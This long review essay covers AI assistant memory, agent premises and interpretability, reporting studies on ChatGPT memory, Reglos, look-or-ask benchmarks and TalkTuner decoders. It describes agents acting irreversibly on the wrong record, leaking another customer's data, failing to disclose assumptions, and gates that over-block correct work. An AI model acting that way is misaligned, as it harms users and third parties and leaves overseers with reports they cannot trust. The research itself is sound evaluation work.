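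OpenAI's ChatGPT has moved from an explicit list of saved memories, which some users can still choose, to a broader summary that it continually updates. Anthropic's Claude has moved the other way, from a summary it wrote every 24 hours to separate topics. Separate entries seem better for correction, since the user can point to one claim and see afterwards whether it is gone, though a summary is quicker to read and probably less likely to contain stale details.

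### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

Dash and colleagues examined what such a memory contains. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants used their GDPR right of access to get their data from OpenAI, then donated it. The researchers searched the files for messages showing that the "bio" tool had updated the memory. They found 2,050 entries from 65 participants and traced each to the user message just before it.

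ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a request. The researchers got this figure by searching the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", which they found in only 84 cases. The search could have missed requests worded differently, and the phrases listed in the paper are English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. The true share of requested entries may therefore be somewhat higher than 4%, but the search would need to have missed hundreds of requests to change the conclusion that users rarely decide what ChatGPT saves.

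About half the entries (52%) had psychological content. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each entry for seven kinds of mental state, including emotions, beliefs and desires, and then checked its own labels. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and they agreed with each other 96% of the time and with the model 93% of the time, so the labels look reliable. Most of these entries were less intimate than the word "psychological" suggests, since 73% of them recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. But some were personal, such as a note that a user feared failure in major career decisions. It is harder for a user to judge whether a note like that is inaccurate, rather than just unwelcome, than to judge whether a note saying they own a car is correct.

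GPT-4o also found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of the entries, and specially protected data such as health information in 7%. These labels are less reliable. On 100 English entries, the two researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74%. The 28% also seems too low legally, because the GDPR counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, which should cover nearly everything in a named user's memory.

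The study's 84% figure for how well memories were grounded in what the user had said is an average of word overlap, not the share of entries that were accurate. The researchers calculated what fraction of the words in each entry also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memories. If ChatGPT had once stored a mistake, a later entry repeating it would have scored well. The overlap fell to 63% when they compared entries only with the user's messages in the same conversation, and to 47% when they used only the message that triggered the entry. Shared words also don't show that an entry kept the user's meaning, since "User likes parrots" shares two of its three words with "User dislikes parrots".

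A better test used GPT-4o to judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Two researchers checked 50 of these cases, ten for each rating, and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Some entries got low ratings only because the supporting text was in a file that GPT-4o didn't have. Others did go beyond what the user had said. One participant typed "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is a good guess but may be wrong if the request was for someone else's party.

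The last two groups make up 9% of the entries, or about 185 doubtful claims, nearly three for each person who had any memories. Someone could check that many in a minute or two. The test favours ChatGPT in two ways. It didn't look for things ChatGPT should have saved but hadn't, and an entry can match what a user said and still be false, because the user was joking, mistaken or has since moved house. OpenAI has changed its memory system since these people used it, so the rates may be different now.

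Dash and colleagues also built a tool for people who would rather not create the entry at all, which suggests a less revealing way to ask the same thing. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In tests on about 36 messages, nearly all the new versions revealed less about the person. The user gives up the convenience of being remembered but has no entry to correct later.

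### Designs that make an entry correctable

Someone who reads the saved memory "User prefers quiet restaurants" may not know whether to correct it. They may have said it two years ago, or said it about their mother, or never said it. A memory system can help by storing context along with the sentence.

Reglos links each fact to the messages it came from, so a person can compare what they said with how the system interpreted it. If the entry reads "User is vegetarian" and the source reads "My sister's coming, so find somewhere vegetarian", the mistake is obvious. Reglos also labels each entry as the user's own belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. Without that label, a saved guess by the assistant can be mistaken for something the user said. Kay's toolkit made much the same distinction thirty years earlier.

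Each fact in Reglos also has two times, one for when it is true and one for when the system recorded it. Suppose a user moves from Leeds to York in March and mentions it in June. With both dates, the system can show that the user has lived in York since March, and that it recommended a dentist in Leeds in April because it had no record of the move until June. With only the June date, the record would wrongly place the user in Leeds until June.

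Reglos never rewrites the text of a fact. When the user changes their mind, it marks the old fact as no longer true and adds the new one, so a wrong update doesn't destroy the entry it replaced. Users can inspect, correct and delete entries in the company's app, and undo changes. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related error in a voice assistant. When a user who normally spends forty dollars on snacks says "only sixty tonight", the system attaches the sixty to that evening's task and leaves the usual forty in memory.

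Reglos also needed to keep a record of what users asked it to forget. An early version treated "please forget that I take sertraline" (an antidepressant) as important to remember and saved it with emphasis. That version answered none of the nine test questions about forgetting correctly. The developers then changed it to mark the matching facts as expired, store the request itself and instruct the model not to rely on anything the user had asked it to forget. The new version answered eight of the nine correctly. However, the system still holds a note about sertraline, much as Gemini kept a trace of Ellis's cats. This may satisfy people who only want the assistant to stop using a claim, but it won't satisfy those who want the company to keep no trace of it.

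On PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about the preferences of invented users, Reglos answered 67.7% correctly, against 53.8% for the best rival memory system. It scored 78.1% on questions about things the user had asked it to forget, but only 35.4% when a preference belonged to someone else, where the rivals scored 20.5% or less. Yang and colleagues explain that extraction often records a sister's or colleague's preference as the user's, and every later step then relies on it. A link to the source message would let the user find this error, though it wouldn't prevent it. Nobody has yet shown that users find such errors, because the benchmark tests only the model's answers, and the paper reports no trial of the editing controls with real people.

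### What users want from memory controls

For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed twelve disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Memory is particularly valuable to some of them, since a blind person or a wheelchair user may otherwise have to explain the same need in every conversation. Errors also burden them more, because correcting an assistant is slow for someone who types with difficulty.

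Five participants discussed being able to see what the assistant stores and where it gets the information in an answer, and all five liked the idea. One called the ability to see and delete memories "a safety net". Another would have shared more if they could see what the assistant would keep. A third wanted the assistant to mention the source of any remembered detail it used, so that old conversations didn't seem to come up at random.

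A finer control, a switch on each message for whether the assistant should remember it, was less popular. Eight people discussed it, and four turned it down. One, who had worked in software for fifteen years, objected that nobody can tell in advance when a detail will be relevant. Another never noticed when the assistant saved something and so wouldn't think to use the switch. A third was content with things as they were, and the fourth didn't want the assistant to remember them at all. The participants were reacting to ideas the interviewer described, and they might feel differently about a working product. Still, their objections are a reason not to ask users to decide at the moment of saving, when they can't yet see what harm an entry might do, rather than a reason not to let them inspect the record later.

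One participant already inspects assistants' memory. This person, who researches topics for clients, found that an assistant had recorded them as working for organisations they had only researched. They now ask each assistant from time to time what it has stored about them, find the answer "90% right" and correct the rest. Few people are likely to be so diligent. Another participant had never checked the memory, and a third learned during the interview that assistants had a memory.

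Some complaints involved entries that were true. A user who reads "caregivers prepare drinks in the morning" on a memory page would find nothing to correct. But because of a detail like this, one participant's assistant ended every reply about drinking water with a reminder to have caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. The participant had stopped trying to fix it and now scrolls past the reminder.

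Corrections also have to last. In a study by Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, 19 people used an emotional-support assistant for 14 days. Remembered experiences made the assistant feel more personal, but it sometimes forgot people's corrections, which made its support fit them less well. Quan and colleagues recommend memory that users can inspect and revise, although their study didn't compare assistants with and without such memory.

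A few of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed wanted less to manage. One thought controls over what passes between conversations would "probably be overwhelming". Another was happy for the assistant to remember everything, as long as nobody else could open the account. Two preferred to leave more judgment to the model, and a third, when offered the switch, suggested that the company train the model better.

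## The case for checking, asking or disclosing before the agent acts

Supporters of a third view would rather deal with premises one action at a time. Before an agent cancels a booking or deletes a folder, they say, it should check the claims that the action relies on and ask the user about any it can't check. If it can undo the action, it may instead go ahead and tell the user at once what it assumed. A memory page, by contrast, lists what an assistant has stored, whether or not it will ever matter. Someone who reads "User prefers quiet restaurants" has to guess what the assistant might do because of it. The page also leaves out many of an agent's premises, because the agent gets them from a search seconds before it acts.

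Checking an agent's premises just before it acts takes users less effort than reviewing a page of notes. They have only a few claims to consider, they know what will happen if one is false, and the agent hasn't yet done any lasting harm. A person who would never open a memory page will probably still answer the question "Which of these two flights do you mean?"

### What a request takes for granted

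A presupposition is a claim that a speaker takes for granted instead of stating. The earlier request to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that there is exactly one. Listeners usually accept presuppositions they hadn't heard before. If a colleague says she has to leave early to collect her sister from the airport, people accept that she has a sister without asking. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that listeners supply a missing presupposition "provided that nobody objects". Zhao and colleagues treat a tool result as a possible objection, so once a search has returned two reservations for Sophia Silva, the agent can no longer accept that there is only one.

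Their standard sets out when an agent may act. Let a be the action, u the user's instruction and Π(u) the set of claims the instruction relies on. As before, σ is the set of states of the world that could have produced everything the agent has observed, and a claim φ is the set of states in which it holds. The action is licensed if every claim φ in Π(u) meets at least one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

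- σ ⊆ φ: the evidence settles the claim, because it holds in every state the agent's observations allow.
- φ ∈ Q_a ∩ V_a: the agent put the claim to the user as an open question (Q_a), and the user decided it in favour of the action or told the agent to go ahead anyway (V_a).
- φ ∈ D_a: the agent told the user about the claim while it could still undo the action.

Suppose the search for Sophia Silva lists every match and returns one reservation. This confirms that she has only one, and the agent can cancel it without interrupting the user. Now suppose the search returns one reservation but gives a total of two, which refutes the claim. The agent can open the second reservation, describe both flights to the user and cancel the one the user picks. If the airline lets passengers restore a cancelled booking, the agent may instead cancel the first and immediately tell the user about the other,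 but if cancellation is final, it has to ask first.

American law has a similar rule for people who act on behalf of others. Zhao and colleagues point out that a human agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

The standard concerns what the agent knew when it acted, so an agent that cancels the right flight by luck has still violated it. The standard is also strict in making no allowance for how unlikely a second Sophia Silva might be, which causes problems later.

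### Why a more careful agent may not help

Some searches return only the first match, even when there are others. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can solve this problem by being careful.

In this example, world w has one matching reservation and world w′ has two, but everything the agent can look up returns the same results in both. The agent chooses its first move from the instruction, which is also the same, so each possible first move has the same probability in both worlds. Any given lookup then returns the same results, so the same is true of the second move. By induction, the worlds remain indistinguishable until the agent acts or asks the user something. If α_w(π) is the probability that an agent following policy π acts in world w before asking anything, then α_w(π) = α_w′(π). An agent that cancels without asking 95% of the time when there is one reservation must also do so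 95% of the time when there are two.

If the results differ slightly between the two worlds, the agent's probability of acting can also differ, but by no more than the total variation distance between the worlds' transcripts. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of transcripts, between a set's probability in one world and its probability in the other. If the distance is 0.05, an agent that acts 95% of the time in one world acts at least 90% of the time in the other.

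A second result covers added safeguards, such as a line in the prompt or a program that reviews the agent's actions. If the worlds look the same, the safeguard must reduce acting by the same amount in both. It can make the agent ask everyone or no one, but not only the people who share a name. To single them out, the agent needs a lookup that returns something different when there are two records. Without one, it has to ask, since the user's answer may differ between the worlds even when the search results don't.

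### Listing a second record or only counting it

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 tasks like the flight cancellation to see what agents do with different search results. Each task gave the agent a search tool, a tool for opening a record, one irreversible action and a system prompt that stated only the agent's role. They ran 36 earlier agents and then the newest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026. The table gives the percentage of runs in which an agent acted. When two records match, the figure should be zero, because nobody has told the agent which one to use.

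| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of another | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| The first of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
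| The first of two, with a total of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both matches | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier agents mostly stopped when they saw both records, but 23 of the 36 still acted more often than not when the search only counted the second. Most could report that count correctly when asked, so they hadn't overlooked it, but they didn't look further, although the second record was one search away. The earlier agents acted in 8% of the runs where they opened it and 74% of the runs where they didn't. These figures alone don't prove that looking made the difference, because careful agents may be more likely both to open the record and to hold back from acting. But the same pattern appeared within a single model. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose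 from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%.

When the records were counted, the newest models opened all of them and never acted on just one of two. When nothing indicated a second record, they acted almost as if there were only one, as the proof requires. The note made them cautious, but it appeared whether there was one reservation or two, so it couldn't help them distinguish the cases. They were equally cautious when there was only one reservation to find, acting in 4 to 13% of those runs.

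A stricter prompt had much the same drawback. Adding a line that told agents to ask if a description fitted several records, or if a record contradicted the user, cut the earlier agents' rate of acting on a counted pair from 54% to 9%. But only seven of the 36 agents became selective, while 16 largely stopped acting even when the search listed a single match. When the search returned only the first match, the line couldn't help any agent tell whether one record matched or two, and every agent's rates of acting in the two cases stayed within nine points of each other.

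The newest models got their perfect scores on short tasks with one thing to check. In longer tasks, slightly older models from the same companies often acted too soon. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested agents on 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and health care. In one example, an agent must confirm that a particular charge is a duplicate and eligible for a refund before refunding it. Looking up a different charge for the same amount doesn't count, even if the refund turns out to be correct. Given the facts and a proposed action, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol correctly judged whether to allow it in 94 to 98% of cases. When they had to gather the evidence themselves and then take one action, they met all the requirements in only 47 to 60%. They often failed because they gave up the investigation early or acted before it was complete. Most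 of these models could therefore apply something like the look-or-ask standard when given the evidence, but were much worse at gathering it.

### When the user states something false

In the second set of tasks, the user gives a reason for the request that the records can contradict, such as saying that a folder is empty when it still holds one item. Such false claims made the older agents less likely to go ahead.

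Here, counting the item in the search results worked as well as displaying it. Among the 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when the claim was true, 28% of runs ended in the action with the count and 29% with the display. Stating the claim also led agents to open the folder more often, in 42% of runs instead of 13%. Stating it didn't make them generally reluctant to act, because they acted more often when the folder really was empty. The newest models acted every time the claim was true and never when it was false.

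A false claim about another record had the opposite effect. When users ended the flight request with "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", although the search found two, the earlier agents that were reliable with one record acted in 78% of runs, up from 65%. GLM-4.7 changed most. Adding the sentence reduced how often it opened the second record from 79% of runs to 5%, and increased how often it acted from 9% to 95%. The newest models still opened both records and never acted.

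Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents tested claims about the record they were about to change, but accepted claims about other records without checking them. That fits the results, but the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. If the folder isn't empty, the user's reason for deleting it is certainly wrong, whereas an agent that picks one of two reservations may have picked the right one. An agent might reasonably treat the non-empty folder as more serious.

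### Telling the user while the action can be undone

Disclosure seems like the most convenient part of the standard, because the user isn't held up by a question. The agent does the job, mentions what it assumed, and undoes the work if the user objects. This only works if the agent does mention the assumption.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving 13 earlier agents a tool to restore whatever they had cancelled or deleted. Several agents that had held back when actions were irreversible now acted more often. Of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs. A user who didn't know there was another reservation had no reason to ask the agent to undo its action.

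Disclosure can also come too late. In the tests with irreversible actions, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other record at the end of 63% of the runs in which it had acted on a counted pair. By then it had cancelled a flight it couldn't restore. The newest models haven't had the reversible test, so they may be better at this. For the earlier agents, it would be safer if the software itself displayed the assumption whenever it offers an undo button.

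### Two customers with the same name

In the retail test, an agent can ask questions and someone answers. The test uses 87 tasks from tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an online shop, and adds the namesake mentioned earlier, who shares the customer's postcode. When the shop's original lookup returned the wrong customer first, the 13 earlier agents in this test revealed that customer's data in more than nine out of ten conversations and changed the wrong account in some.

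The researchers compared four lookups. The original lookup returned the first match. The complete lookup returned every match, and the masked lookup did the same but hid part of each house number. The street check returned no account until the customer gave a street address that matched one. In the results below, the simulated customer knew their street and gave it if asked. The figures are percentages of conversations, averaged over whether the other customer came first or second in the shop's records. A leak means the agent repeated something specific to the other customer, such as an order number or email address. If the agent named only the other customer's street, that is counted separately.

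| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Leaked other customer's data | Named other customer's street | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one customer (for comparison) | – | – | – | 66.0 |
| Original | 12.9 | 46.0 | 14.2 | 38.4 |
| Complete | 4.2 | 30.1 | 11.1 | 54.9 |
| Masked | 0.9 | 7.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Street check | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.5 |

Showing agents both customers made them much less likely to change the wrong account, but it also let them reveal the other customer's details. The masked lookup reduced that problem but created a smaller one, because agents read out both partly hidden addresses to find out which customer they were dealing with. This told the requester which street the other customer lived on. An agent can therefore follow the look-or-ask standard and still harm someone by the way it asks.

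The street check prevented both harms with no measurable drop in completed tasks. This result follows from the design, since the lookup never returns the other account to a customer who truthfully gives their own street. The check both told the agent which detail to ask for and withheld the accounts until the customer supplied it. An agent told to ask for the street but given an ordinary lookup might do nearly as well. The check is also weak proof of identity, because anyone who knows where a customer lives could pass it.

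Newer models had the same problem with the original lookup. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol changed the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations when the other customer came first. They never did so with the complete lookup.

How often this happens in practice depends on the tools. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the source code of 418 lookup tools, including many that connect models to commercial services. In the sample of such connectors and toolkits, about 40% of the tools that limit their results gave no sign that more might exist, usually because the connector's developer had left out the one the underlying service supplied. But nearly all of these tools return at least ten records, so two customers with the same name would both appear. Only four of the 418 clearly returned just the first of several people or things with the same details. The wrong-account rate is therefore a good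 measure of how agents behave with a bad lookup, but it gives little information about how often they get one. Restoring the missing sign is easy and would take less work than training every model to check for missing results.

### Premise governance

The look-or-ask standard applies separately to each action. Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, proposes premise governance, a more permanent arrangement in which the software keeps a record of the premises behind a decision and how far the user has accepted each one. It is meant for difficult professional decisions, where the results come too late to show which assumption was wrong.

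Every premise has one of four statuses. It begins as a draft, meaning that someone has assumed it. It becomes contested if new evidence or a person's objection conflicts with it, committed if the evidence meets a threshold set by the expert using the system, and rejected if it turns out to be wrong. The software records which premises each action depends on and blocks the action until all of them are committed. The expert can override the block, but the software then logs the risk. The language model can propose changes of status, but a separate program decides whether the rules allow them. Jain doesn't rely on the model's own account of its reasons, because a fluent justification is not a record that someone can inspect and edit.

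Jain illustrates the idea with a physics teacher, Dr. Di, whose assistant sets exercises for a student called Ty. Ty scores 85% on routine drills, above the teacher's target of 80%, so Dr. Di prepares to move on to harder material. That decision depends on the premise that a good drill score shows understanding. But in class Ty can't explain why forces come in equal and opposite pairs, which casts doubt on the premise. The assistant shows the teacher this one premise and suggests testing it by having Ty teach the idea back and solve a slightly different problem. Ty fails to justify the procedures, and Dr. Di changes the teaching before moving on.

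No database lookup could have settled that premise. Under the look-or-ask standard, a claim is settled only if the evidence rules out every possibility in which the claim is false, and evidence about what a test score means rarely does that. Jain's threshold lets the teacher act on good evidence instead of certainty, so a committed premise can still be false. Jain also uses "premise" more broadly, for goals and standards of evidence as well as claims of fact.

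There is no direct evidence that premise governance works. Jain built no system and ran no experiment. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* is an argument with an invented example, and Jain's earlier *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (2025) was a research agenda. Jain predicts three testable results: experts should reach equally good decisions faster, wrongly accept or override the assistant's advice less often, and spend less time re-arguing matters they settled in earlier sessions. The first prediction is the boldest, because we would normally expect blocking actions to slow people down.

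The closest thing to a test is a study of whether agents remember what users have agreed to. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of long conversations in which an assistant offers to do something in future, such as decline sales pitches. In one version the user accepts, and in the other they ignore the offer and change the subject. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. Whether the user agreed is a factual premise, and existing memory systems handle it badly. When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept a record of an ignored offer, they stored it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86 to 100% of the time.

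Chen and colleagues then added a ledger showing who proposed each arrangement and whether the user had accepted it, and a gate that checked the ledger and the original conversation before any consequential action. With one memory system, the rate of unauthorised actions fell from 0.44 to 0.08 for an agent based on Qwen3.8-Flash and from 0.30 to 0.09 for one based on DeepSeek-Flash. The share of pairs in which the agent got both versions right rose from 21% to 51% for Qwen and from 17% to 36% for DeepSeek, so the agents still got at least one version wrong in 49% and 64% of pairs. In a test with a different memory system, adding the ledger to the gate helped DeepSeek but made no significant difference to Qwen. These results support blocking actions until someone has confirmed the premises, and give weaker support to recording whether each premise has been confirmed.

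*LedgerAgent* (2026) used a similar design for customer service. Its ledger stores the facts that lookups return, and its gate checks each proposed change against those facts and the company's rules. Agents followed the rules more consistently, but still missed actions they should have taken and filled in some details incorrectly. Neither experiment involved professionals making the kind of uncertain decisions Jain has in mind.

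### When the user is the one who is mistaken

Checking and asking both require the agent to know which claims a request relies on. Zhao and colleagues chose the claim in their tests, and a number in the search result contradicted it. Users' mistakes are often less obvious. For example, a programmer who sees an error saying that a package is missing may ask an agent to reinstall it, when the package is already installed and the program is running in a different Python environment. The agent can reinstall the package as asked without fixing the error.

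*BASIS* contains 390 cases of this kind, drawn from software, education, culture and personal preferences. A model wrote the users' mistaken beliefs and the conversations, and another model scored the answers against a checklist. Its scores mostly agreed with those of human judges. When the researchers only asked for help, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 24 points out of 100. When they told it to work out what the user believed and use that in its answer, it averaged 37. A general instruction to think step by step raised the average only to 26, so extra reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gain. Telling the model to work out the user's beliefs didn't help in every case, and Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse with that instruction on questions about preferences.

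A longer conversation helped much more. With the same instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 after seeing ten turns of the user's earlier attempts, partly because the user's actions reveal the mistake. An agent given only a one-line request may have no way to know that something is wrong until it investigates.

In one case, a cook tried to make stock for a Chinese hot pot by stirring sesame paste into boiling water, as if it were a stock cube. InternLM, a Chinese open model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to help it dissolve. This was sensible chemistry, but it relied on the cook's mistaken premise that the paste was a base for stock. GPT-5 explained that the paste was a dipping sauce.

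The researchers also had software engineers review 100 real coding sessions between people and agents, each more than eight turns long. In 47 of them, the user's instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both. Agents noticed and dealt with the underlying problem in nine of these sessions and simply followed the instruction in 22. In the other 16, they asked a question that assumed the user's mistaken view of the problem was correct. For example, the answer to "Which version of the package should I reinstall?" doesn't tell the agent whether reinstalling will help.

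In 24 of the 47 sessions, the instruction only left something out, and longer sessions probably include more tasks that have run into trouble, so these numbers don't mean that nearly half of users are wrong about the facts. The 16 misdirected questions are still a problem for the look-or-ask standard, because an agent can apply it to a doubtful premise only after noticing the premise.

### The cost of asking

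The obvious objection is that an agent that keeps asking questions is of little use. Before the researchers altered it, the shop in the retail test had 500 customers, and no two shared both a name and a postcode. With a lookup that returns only the first match, an agent that followed the standard would have had to ask every customer about a namesake who didn't exist.

In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) measured how caution affects the share of tasks an agent completes. They gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when the company employs several people of that name. Agents that acted directly chose the wrong person, document or meeting in 26% of runs and completed the task correctly in 74%. The researchers then added a gate that let an agent act only if one candidate was clearly more likely than the rest. This prevented every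 wrong choice, but task completion fell to 32%. With a stricter gate, which also required the agent to record its evidence, completion fell to 26%.

The first gate stopped the agent in about 68% of runs, made up of roughly 26% where the agent would have been wrong and 42% where it would have been right. The gate therefore blocked about eight correct actions for every five mistakes. That is a poor tradeoff for opening a document, though it may be a good one for deleting a customer's records. Babu and Indukuri point out that the gates never prompted a question about a request with only one plausible target. The needless questions all came from requests where several targets looked possible but the available details were enough to pick one.

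The objection is weaker than these figures suggest, because nobody answered the agents' questions. The test counted a question as an uncompleted task, but a real user might have replied "Alex Chen", and the agent could then have sent the email. In the retail test, where a simulated customer did reply, the street check brought completion to 66.5%, compared with 66.0% with only one customer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol together completed 64 of 80 tasks with the check and 67 with only one customer.

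Asking did cause agents to fail tasks when the customer couldn't give the answer. In one version of the retail test, the lookup always warned that other customers might match, even though no two customers shared a name. The researchers also added a rule telling agents not to accept a name and postcode after such a warning until the customer supplied something that identified a single account, such as an email address. The simulated customers had no email address to give. The two newest models followed the rule correctly and completed two of 80 tasks, down from 67. The earlier agents' completion rate fell much less, from 66% to 52%, presumably because they followed the rule less strictly.

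A useless answer can be worse than none, because the agent may take it as permission. With the original lookup, including a version with the warning, the two newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about it. In ten of those cases, the customer's reply didn't distinguish the two accounts. In the other four, the customer told the agent to continue with an account the agent had described as verified.

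So a designer can avoid most of the burden of asking by having the agent check the records first and ask only when they conflict, and by choosing a question that the user can answer and that distinguishes the candidates. For minor actions, it also makes sense to weigh how likely and how harmful a mistake would be against the bother of a question. Jain's proposal includes this weighing, but the standard of Zhao and colleagues does not. Saving a copy of the wrong reservation to the user's own folder does little harm, and most people would probably prefer that to being asked.

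All these completion figures come from simulations. In the retail test, the customer was played by a language model, which doesn't tire of questions. A person who receives ten a day may start approving them without reading, and the agent would then record as resolved a premise the user never considered.

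## The case for reading beliefs from inside the model

An agent can check or ask about a premise only if it has identified the premise, and it can disclose one only by putting it into words. Supporters of a fourth view think these methods miss too much, and would rather read a model's premises from its activations, the numbers inside the network, and show people the result. A model may treat a customer as poor without ever writing that down, and if the customer asks, its answer may differ from the assumption it acts on.

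The argument applies best to inferences about the user. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro because it has taken the user to be French. It never states this assumption, and no memory page lists it, since no software stored it. People also can't easily guess what a model has inferred. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 Americans judged what a model could infer about someone from short pieces of text, and did little better than chance.

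### TalkTuner

The first working version of this idea was TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues built at Harvard in 2024. The dashboard sat next to the conversation and showed what the model assumed about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, updating as the user typed. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta.

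To read these assumptions, the researchers had language models write conversations with invented users whose characteristics they knew. They ran LLaMa2Chat on each conversation and recorded the activations at one position in one layer, a list x of 5,120 numbers. Then they trained a linear probe for each category, such as "adolescent":

p(x) = σ(θ · x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ · x))

The probe multiplies each number in x by a weight from the list θ, adds up the results and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the value is close to 1 for adolescents and close to 0 for everyone else. The probes did much better than chance on invented conversations that weren't used in training. With real users, their predictions of age, gender and education were correct almost four times in five after six exchanges.

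A user could also correct the model by choosing another category. The software then changed the activations to x′ = x + Nv, where v is the direction associated with the chosen category and N sets the strength of the change. The researchers trained a separate set of probes to find these directions, because the best probes for reading the activations were less effective for steering the model.

In one example, about flights to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested direct flights when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to high, but only connecting flights when they set it to low. The user had said nothing about money, and airlines' schedules are the same for everyone. Without the dashboard, a user the model classified as poor would have had no reason to suspect that a direct flight existed.

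Nineteen people tried the system on tasks such as planning a trip. They generally liked seeing the model's assumptions, some noticed stereotyped answers, and the controls made them feel more in charge. These results are encouraging, but the study was small and short, and it mostly recorded people's opinions of a prototype. The dashboard covered only four characteristics in fixed categories, with two genders, so it could not have shown a false belief that the user was vegetarian.

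Other models besides LLaMa2Chat also make such assumptions. In a follow-up by the same group, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) traced how details about the user changed a model's internal representation of that user. They found that this representation influenced the output of every model they tested.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, made the case for such dashboards to a wider public in *The Atlantic* in 2025, arguing that people should know what models assume about them. Someone who gets worse advice because a model has guessed their age or income sees only their own answers, so they can't tell that another person would have got better ones. The company behind the chatbot could also study those guesses and use them to sell or persuade without the user knowing about them. The argument applies to correct guesses as well as mistakes, since a company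 can exploit both.

### Decoders for what a model assumes about its user

Each TalkTuner probe is trained to answer one question, which its designers chose in advance. A decoder is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, so a person can ask it new questions, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

Training a decoder requires examples with known answers. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce point out that these answers should be what the model believes about the user, rather than the user's real characteristics. If a model takes a woman for a man, the decoder should report "man", because the model will act on that premise. They therefore defined a revealed belief, which they infer from the model's behaviour. They add follow-up requests to a conversation, collect the model's responses, have a second model judge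 what each response assumes about the user, and average the judgments. If the model answers "Where can I renew my driver's license?" with an office in Tokyo, it has revealed a belief that the user lives in Japan.

They built the training data in these steps:

1. They listed 80 characteristics, such as marital status and how often someone exercises, and wrote hidden instructions that revealed one of them ("The user is a mother of 2 children").
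2. They paired each instruction with a user's question whose answer should depend on that characteristic.
3. They kept only the pairs where the model's responses showed that it had used the information. This left about 79,000 examples for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 110,000 for one with 70 billion.
4. They recorded activations from the user's question alone, so that the decoder couldn't simply copy the hidden instruction.
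5. They trained a copy of the Llama model to answer questions about those activations.

The hardest test used real conversations between people and chatbots, where clues about the user are subtle. The smaller model's decoder gave the user's actual gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% from asking the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, in 73% of cases, and that belief is what a person would need to know to correct the model.

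The advantage of reading activations over asking the model was mainly in gender, which models may avoid discussing. For other characteristics, direct questions often worked about as well. The larger model was much worse at stating the user's gender when asked. It was right in 26% of cases with an open question and 6% with multiple choice, while its decoder was right in 47%. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, but they compared only two models from one family.

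They also used the decoder to change what the model assumed, by adjusting the activations until the decoder's output changed. This worked well when the decoder read every layer of the model. When it read only a middle layer, its output soon changed to the new characteristic, but the model kept behaving much as before. A dashboard built on such a decoder could indicate that a user's correction had worked when it hadn't.

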